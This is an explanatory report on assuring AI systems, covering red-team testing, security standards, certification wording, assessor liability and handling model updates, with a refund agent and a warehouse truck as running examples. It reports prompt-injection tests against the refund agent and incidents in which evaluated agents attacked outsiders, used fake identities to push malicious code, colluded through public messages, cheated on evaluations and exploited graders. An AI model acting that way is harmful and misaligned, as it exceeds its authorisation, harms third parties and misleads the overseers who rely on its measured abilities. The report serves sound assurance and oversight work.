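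The success rates need qualification. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. Nobody was actively defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, which makes the tests weaker evidence that an outsider could have got in. The abstract of the technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), mentions the safeguards but not the error. Many readers see only the abstract, so an assurance provider should disclose a mistake like this there.

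Readers learn more from how much effort testers spent than from how many attempts they made. AISI has found that letting an agent use more computing changes its measured ability, so a test in which no attack succeeds may only have been too limited to find one that would. A useful report on the refund agent might state that four experienced testers, who knew its instructions and defences, spent 300 hours attacking it and obtained no payment above the limit. A retailer can compare that effort with what a fraudster could gain.

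The report also needs an early review date. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Someone who runs a downloaded model can remove its safeguards, so a retailer should expect many more people to have access to today's best AI attacking abilities within a year.

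### Retesting after a repair

Suppose the testers obtain a false refund by adding a fake message from head office, and the retailer blocks that wording and asks for a retest. Repeating the original attack will show only whether that wording is blocked. The testers should also try other wordings, other languages and other routes, such as an attachment. They should then report whether the retailer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked one example of it.

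Repairs can harm honest customers. A filter that rejects any message containing the word "instructions" will also reject a customer's complaint that a bookcase arrived without assembly instructions. The retest should therefore measure wrongful refusals again. The truck needs equally broad retests if the manufacturer retrains its network to recognise people in patterned jackets.

ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. It also recommends giving customers preview access and numbered versions, which would let the retailer test a new language model before it replaced the old one.

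### Security standards and certificates

Several standards cover parts of this work, but not all of them can lead to a certificate.

| Document | Subject | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | Accredited bodies certify organisations |
| IEC 62443 series | Industrial control systems, their parts, and the companies that make and run them | Certification bodies cover components, systems and development processes |
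| ETSI EN 304 223 | Basic security of AI models and systems | An assessor can check conformity, but the standard sets up no certification scheme |
| NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* | Names for attacks and defences | None, because it contains no requirements |

IEC 62443 is the most relevant to the truck's controller and wireless connection. Its security levels run from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled, determined attackers with extensive resources). Unlike a SIL, a security level describes the attacker the equipment should withstand, so a controller can have a high SIL and a low security level.

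An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is useful evidence about the retailer's passwords, suppliers and incident plans. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the buyer should check whether the certified scope includes the refund agent. Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor IEC 62443 requires anyone to try prompt injection on the agent.

EN 304 223 fills some of that gap. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says it builds on the UK government's voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security and on guidelines from the NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA. The standard has 13 principles, which range from staff training to the disposal of old models. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing conformity. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. It is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act,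 so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

Many of its requirements leave room for judgement. A system must "withstand adversarial AI attacks", for example, but the standard doesn't specify how strong the attacks should be or how many may succeed. Two assessors could reach different verdicts on the refund agent, so they should publish the tests they based their verdicts on. AIUC-1 is more specific about agents and does offer a certificate.

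NIST's vocabulary is voluntary, and NIST expressly makes no recommendation on how much risk to accept. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to several uses of AI, including agents. The adapted controls would give assessors something closer to a checklist.

### When safety and security conflict

Security engineers want to install a patch within days of learning about a weakness, while safety engineers want to assess its effect before changing anything. Suppose a researcher finds that anyone within range of the truck's wireless connection can take over its controller. The safety certificate covers the old software, and assessing the patch will take six weeks. Installing the patch at once might delay the brakes, because the change is untested, but waiting would give an attacker six weeks to exploit the weakness.

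The warehouse can often reduce the danger in the meantime. It could disconnect the trucks from the network and have staff load their routes by cable, or stop using them where people walk. ETSI requires developers to provide security updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they can't. The assessor should ask for that plan, check that the warehouse has practised it, and find out who has the authority to withdraw the trucks from service.

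Good design makes the choice easier. The wireless connection can run on its own computer, which can send the safety controller only a few simple commands. Engineers can then patch that computer without changing the braking software, though they still have to show that the separation works.

Other conflicts come from the security measures themselves. Suppose the manufacturer makes the truck's components authenticate every message, and this adds 0.1 seconds to the reaction time. At 2 metres per second, the truck travels another 0.2 metres before braking, and a person walking towards it covers 0.1 metres. The network must now detect people at 7.3 metres instead of 7. A password on the emergency stop button would keep out saboteurs, but the truck might kill someone while a worker types it in.

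The safest response to a newly discovered attack on the refund agent might be to switch off its access to payments. Employees would then have to handle every refund, and honest customers would wait longer. The retailer should decide beforehand how large a suspected fraud must be to justify that delay.

### Protecting the client and containing the tests

An assurance provider becomes a target itself because it may hold a client's model weights, customer conversations and a list of attacks that work. Together, these are worth more to a criminal than most of what the client keeps in one place. The provider should store them separately, limit who can read them and delete them on an agreed date. The published report can describe the type and severity of each weakness without giving enough detail for anyone to repeat the attack.

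Test environments can also leak information. In April 2026, AISI described placing an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. A provider that tests several clients' systems on one platform should check that one client's agent can't learn about another client.

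Tests can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and found that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other.

AISI also had an incident that month, although its agents did not escape from their sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security challenge. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as was common practice when measuring what a model can do. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

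In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI blames several of its own decisions. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible by the intended route. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, so the alarm came from general security monitoring. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm.

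The incident also affected the measurements. One agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Those runs were not independent, so a success in one of them is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. In the same month, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An assessor who counts successes without reading what the agents did may credit a model with a skill it didn't use.

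AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October. By then it had tightened its internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The underlying problem remains. In September, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

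Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that US agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance in October on securing sandboxes and independent testing. Much of what AISI learned also applies to smaller providers. A firm that attacks the refund agent should use a copy with invented customers and a payment tool that moves no money. It should block all outgoing connections except those the test needs, and have someone watching who can stop the test. It also needs written permission from the retailer, the model's supplier and the company that hosts the servers, because an attack on the agent passes through all three parties' systems.

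## Issuing the result and keeping it valid as the system changes

After the tests and attacks, the provider has to state its result in a document that people who did not see the work can use. Most of them will read only about a page. That page has to stay accurate even though the AI system may change within weeks of its assessment.

### Certificates, test reports and opinions

Providers sign three main kinds of document, and a badge that says "independently assessed" could refer to any of them.

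| Document | What the provider states | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A product, organisation or person meets a named standard | Usually several years, subject to surveillance audits |
| Test report | A particular item gave these results in these tests | The dates of the tests |
| Auditor's opinion | A claim is true, or a set of controls worked, judged against stated criteria | A past date or period |

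A test report may not state whether the results are good enough. For example, a laboratory can correctly report that the truck's network missed 7% of people and leave the buyer to find out that this is far too many.

Accountants have the most developed rules for opinions on subjects other than financial accounts. These rules are in IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard that other professions can also use if their ethics and quality control are at least as demanding. To give reasonable assurance under the standard, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The standard also allows limited assurance, for which the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk. Neither level eliminates the risk (ICAEW, *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*).

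Readers can tell the levels of assurance apart by the wording. A reasonable assurance opinion on the refund agent might read, "In our opinion, the agent wrongly refused fewer than 1% of valid requests in September." A limited assurance conclusion would read, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the agent wrongly refused 1% or more." The second can sound like confirmation that nothing is wrong, though the practitioner may have relied mainly on interviews and monthly totals. ISAE 3000 therefore requires a limited assurance report to state that its level of assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

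The standard treats the level of assurance as a professional judgement that can't ordinarily be quantified, so neither reasonable nor limited assurance corresponds to a percentage such as 95% confidence. A provider with a statistical result should report the sample size and the bound alongside the level of assurance. It can also give separate conclusions at different levels, such as reasonable assurance on the £100 limit and limited assurance on how the agent handles complaints.

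The practitioner modifies the conclusion if evidence is missing or a claim is wrong. Suppose the retailer can't produce its email logs. The practitioner could give a qualified conclusion, which is favourable "except for" email. If no logs exist at all, the practitioner should disclaim a conclusion. If the logs show that the agent refused 4% of valid requests, the conclusion on that claim should be adverse.

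### What the statement must name

A usable statement names at least:

- the version of every part that affects the result, including the language model and the retailer's instructions to it
- the operating conditions, such as languages, channels, lighting or loads
- the criteria and methods, with sample sizes and who ran the tests
- what the assessor left out, and any evidence the client withheld
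- findings that the client has not yet fixed
- who the statement is for
- its expiry date, and the changes that end it sooner

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, but New York's hiring audits show the worry is justified. Kim and colleagues' report template includes recommendations for improvement, which certification auditors may not offer.

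Here is a misleading statement about the refund agent:

> Independent experts have certified that our AI refund agent is safe, secure and fair. It makes the right decision 99.4% of the time and has withstood every attack.

A sound statement about the same assessment would be longer:

> The assessor examined the refund agent that UK customers used in English, by chat and email, from 1 September to 30 November 2026. The agent used language model version 7.1 and instruction set 42, with a £100 limit. The payment software blocked every test refund above the limit that lacked an employee's approval. In a random sample of 2,000 valid requests, the agent wrongly refused 12 (0.6%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.97%), which meets the criterion of fewer than 1%. Four testers who knew the agent's defences attacked it for 300 hours. None obtained a payment above the limit, but two obtained smaller refunds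 with altered photographs, and the retailer has not fixed this weakness. The assessor did not examine telephone calls, credit decisions or the model's training data. This statement is for the retailer and its payment company. It expires on 31 May 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools, access rights or limit changes without the assessor's review.

The 99.4% in the first statement is a real result, but it comes only from valid requests and does not measure how often the agent pays invalid ones. "Certified" is wrong because the assessor issued no certificate. The claim about attacks is false because two attacks succeeded.

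### Who can rely on it, and what the provider risks

The retailer has a contract with the provider and can sue if the provider did the work badly. Contracts usually cap the damages, often at a multiple of the fee. If the fee was £40,000 and the cap is twice that, the retailer can recover at most £80,000, even if a weakness the provider should have found costs the retailer £500,000.

A customer or payment company has no such contract and would normally have to prove negligence, including that the provider owed it a duty of care, which can be difficult. In the 1995 *Nicholas H* case, a surveyor from a ship classification society had let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank. The UK's highest court held that the society owed no duty to the cargo's owners. Courts elsewhere may decide differently, as the litigation over PIP's breast implants shows. A provider can reduce its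 exposure by naming the statement's intended readers, but naming only the retailer is unconvincing if the provider lets the retailer publish the statement to attract customers.

The provider needs good records to defend its work. ISAE 3000 requires enough documentation for an experienced practitioner with no connection to the job to understand what the assessor did and why. If the assessor found evidence that contradicted the conclusion, the file must show how the assessor dealt with it.

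Professional indemnity insurance covers some of the remaining risk. Policies commonly cover only claims made while they are in force, so a provider that stops paying premiums may have no cover for old work. AI assessment also concentrates risk. If a provider uses the same faulty grading model for 40 clients, all 40 might claim in the same year.

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would protect some providers from almost all of this liability. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It followed the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which already contained a liability shield for IVOs, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

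Under the bill, only people who suffered serious physical injury, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a frontier model it had assessed. They would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm, so carelessness would not be enough. A business that lost its premises could not recover the loss, even if the IVO's wilful misconduct caused it.

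The case for a shield is that the bill's definition of a catastrophe includes damage above $1 billion, which no assurance firm could pay. Without protection, large firms might stay out and leave the work to small ones with little to lose. The objection is that people usually take more care when mistakes cost them money. The bill relies instead on licensing. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Losing a licence is a serious penalty, but it doesn't compensate anyone. A high cap on damages would keep more of the incentive to take care while still letting firms buy insurance. The shield covers only catastrophic risks from frontier models, so it wouldn't protect assessors of the truck or the refund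 agent.

Other proposals would protect the developer. The first version of California's SB 813 gave developers civil immunity for harm from certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another version, recorded by CalMatters, replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. The final law contains neither. In late 2025, Fathom, a group that backed SB 813, was still promoting certification in exchange for some legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Shielding developers puts more pressure on assessors, because a certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth far more to the client than one that only reassures buyers.

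### Three ways to handle change

Conventional certification covers a fixed version of the product, and the manufacturer must repeat the affected phases of development for any modified version. This is reliable but slow, and it can discourage the manufacturer from correcting a known weakness in its network.

The EU AI Act allows more changes without a new assessment. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if its current user keeps using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Commission's *Recital 128* page counts as substantial any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and any change of intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that its developer specified in advance and that were assessed at the start don't count. The Act's definition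 of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned in the initial assessment, which should help developers who retrain a model before each release.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed procedure for planned changes to medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, whether engineers or software carry them out. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission.

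The truck's manufacturer could adopt a similar plan. It might allow engineers to retrain the same type of network on more images from Hall A if the new version meets fixed targets for all 108 combinations of posture, clothing, lighting and concealment. It would not allow them to run the truck faster or use it in a second warehouse.

Under such a plan, much of the assessor's confidence rests on a test rather than on a particular version, so the test has to stay trustworthy. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA guidance calls for sequestered test data, which developers can't use for training. For the truck, the assurance provider could hold the test images itself and replace some after each use.

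Small losses can also add up. If each update may be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, the tenth could be 2 points worse than the original without any update failing. The manufacturer should therefore compare every version with the one that the provider originally assessed. Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks US clearance by comparing a new device with an older one, the law requires it to use the older device as it was before any changes under that device's plan.

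*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) notes that approval in both the US and the EU was designed for products that don't change, and presents the change plan as the way to accommodate AI agents that keep changing. A change plan works for changes a manufacturer can describe, but an agent that invents its own improvements may make changes that aren't covered by any plan specific enough for an assessor to evaluate.

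### Sorting updates

Providers need a routine for deciding how much work an update requires. The assessor can ask these questions in order:

1. What changed? Compare file hashes, settings, permissions and supplier versions with those in the statement. Treat a part as new if nobody can establish what changed in it.
2. Which claims depend on that part? The safety case should show this. If none do, record the reason and take no action.
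3. Does the update add a use, a tool, a permission or a new operating condition? If so, fully reassess the affected claims, starting with the hazard analysis.
4. Does it replace or retrain a model that a claim depends on? If so, gather fresh evidence for that claim.
5. For any other change, can a few tests show that the old evidence still applies? If so, run a partial retest, with pass marks set beforehand. If the system fails, or no such tests exist, fully reassess the claim.

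One update can require different amounts of work for different claims.

| Update | No action | Partial retest | Full reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera firmware | Brake strength, speed limiter | Picture rate, delay, image quality and a sample of staged encounters | Detection, if the pictures differ noticeably |
| Retrained detector | Brake strength, speed limiter | Processing time on the truck's computer | Detection in all 108 combinations, and resistance to printed patterns |
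| Supplier's silent replacement of the refund agent's model | Limits that the payment and order software enforces | Whether the agent still enters the right order and amount | Wrongful refusals, and resistance to persuasion by fraudsters |

The firmware update could affect safety even if its release notes mention only a repair to the network connection. Suppose it also lengthens the exposure in dim light, so that the camera takes 8 pictures a second instead of 10. Three pictures then take 0.375 seconds instead of 0.3. In the extra 0.075 seconds, the truck and a person walking towards it come 0.225 metres closer, so the neural network has to detect people at about 7.2 metres instead of 7. The assessor can discover the change in an afternoon by pointing two cameras, one with each version, at the same scene.

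Retraining the detector to fix one weakness can also alter its other behaviour, although the manufacturer will want to test only that weakness. The brake tests remain valid.

In the third case, the retailer first has to notice that the model has been replaced. It can ask the supplier for a fixed version, and send the model the same 200 test requests every night to see whether the pattern of answers changes. If it discovers a replacement, it should find out when it happened, because the claim about wrongful refusals has had no support since then. Employees can review every refusal until the provider has tested the new model.

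Retailers also edit their agents' instructions often, perhaps 200 times a year, and no provider can fully reassess an agent that frequently. The practical solution is a change plan, in which the retailer and provider agree which edits are covered and which tests each edit must pass. The provider later checks a sample of the edits. The sample should include some that the retailer classed as needing no action, since that classification always means the least work for the retailer.

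### How monitoring triggers a reassessment

Some changes, such as a new kind of fraud or a new range of fragile products, come from outside the system, so nobody announces an update. The retailer can detect their effects by having people check a random sample of valid requests each month.

Suppose the agent normally wrongly refuses 0.5% of valid requests. If the retailer checks 2,000 cases a month, it should expect 10 errors on average. If nothing has changed, 18 or more errors will occur by chance in about 1.4% of months. If the retailer chose 18 as its alarm threshold, it would therefore get a false alarm about once every six years.

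| Alarm at | False alarms if the rate stays at 0.5% | Chance of an alarm in one month if the rate doubles to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 errors | About one a year | 90% |
| 18 errors | About one in 6 years | 70% |
| 20 errors | About one in 25 years | 53% |

A lower threshold gives more false alarms but less delay. If the rate doubles, a threshold of 15 triggers an alarm after an average of 1.1 months of checks, compared with 1.9 months for a threshold of 20. With 20,000 valid requests a month, each month of delay means another 100 customers wrongly refused. A false alarm might require only two days of extra checking, in which case 15 is the better choice. After an alarm, the retailer could check another 2,000 cases before taking any drastic action.

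Smaller, more frequent samples help detect sudden failures. If the retailer checks 500 cases a week and sets the alarm at 7 errors, the chance of a false alarm is again about 1.4%, but per week instead of per month. A doubled error rate takes about four weeks to trigger the alarm, while a jump to 5% would almost certainly trigger it in the first week. These figures assume that errors are independent. A single badly packed product could cause a cluster of wrong refusals, and therefore more false alarms.

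Counting errors this way is no use for the truck's main claim. If 100 trucks run day and night and fail dangerously at the permitted rate of once per million hours, the chance of even one such failure in the first month is about 7%. A single dangerous failure should therefore trigger a reassessment. The manufacturer can also watch for earlier signs, such as a gradual fall in the distance at which the network first detects people.

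### Incidents, suspension and withdrawal

The provider can respond only if it hears about problems, so the contract should set a deadline for the client to report incidents and changes. Legal deadlines may be stricter. The EU AI Act gives the developer of a high-risk system at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, or 10 if someone has died. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give frontier developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

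An assessor then compares the incident with the claims. One wrongful refusal is consistent with a claim of fewer than 1%. But if the refund agent shows a customer somebody else's order even once, the claim that it never does so is false.

If a claim is in serious doubt, the provider should suspend it during the investigation. After the model was silently replaced, for instance, the provider could suspend the claim about wrongful refusals and leave the claim about the £100 limit in force. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a suspension should rarely last longer than six months. If the client hasn't fixed the problem by then, the provider withdraws the certificate or removes the failed part from its scope.

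A withdrawal notice should give the reason, so that people who relied on the statement can tell whether they are affected. Someone who relied on it in May is affected if the provider's test was faulty from the start, but not if the notice was issued because the system changed in June. The provider also needs a public register, because a customer who saved a copy of the certificate won't otherwise learn that it has been withdrawn. The House bill would require IVOs to send the government and the developer a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid.

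A provider can withdraw a certificate, but only the truck's owner or a public authority can stop the truck, so the provider may need to warn both. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of frontier models when a catastrophic risk is imminent. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90, with renewals if the danger continued.

### Whether continuous assurance strengthens or dilutes a certificate

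DNV wants assurance to continue throughout an AI system's life, with real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) similarly proposes that regulators of clinical AI replace one-time approval with continuing proof that a system stays within set limits on risk. Systems with a stable record could then have fewer reviews. This approach seems right for the refund agent, because a sample of last month's decisions is much better evidence about the agent than a two-year-old certificate for a model the supplier has since replaced.

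A certificate has value because an independent person assessed the system against fixed criteria and could have failed it. A live dashboard may involve no such decision. The client usually collects the data and may ask to relax a threshold that keeps causing alarms. A provider that earns a monthly fee for monitoring also has a reason to keep the arrangement going. Monitoring detects many failures only after they have harmed someone, which is tolerable when a refund is delayed but not when a truck hits a worker.

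Cheap monitoring may also depend on language models to grade the results. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites evidence that graders from different model families can make the same mistakes, and that models trained against a grader's medical criteria can learn to exploit those criteria. It notes that several of these findings rest mainly on preprints. Still, if a developer uses the same grader to choose updates and to monitor them, scores could rise while the system gets worse.

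Allowing monitoring to shorten how long a certificate is valid, but never extend it, keeps most of the benefit without the dilution. The retailer's monthly figures could suspend a claim automatically, but only an assessor who had checked how the retailer drew its samples could restore or renew it. The truck needs a full assessment before release and after each retraining, however good its monitoring looks.
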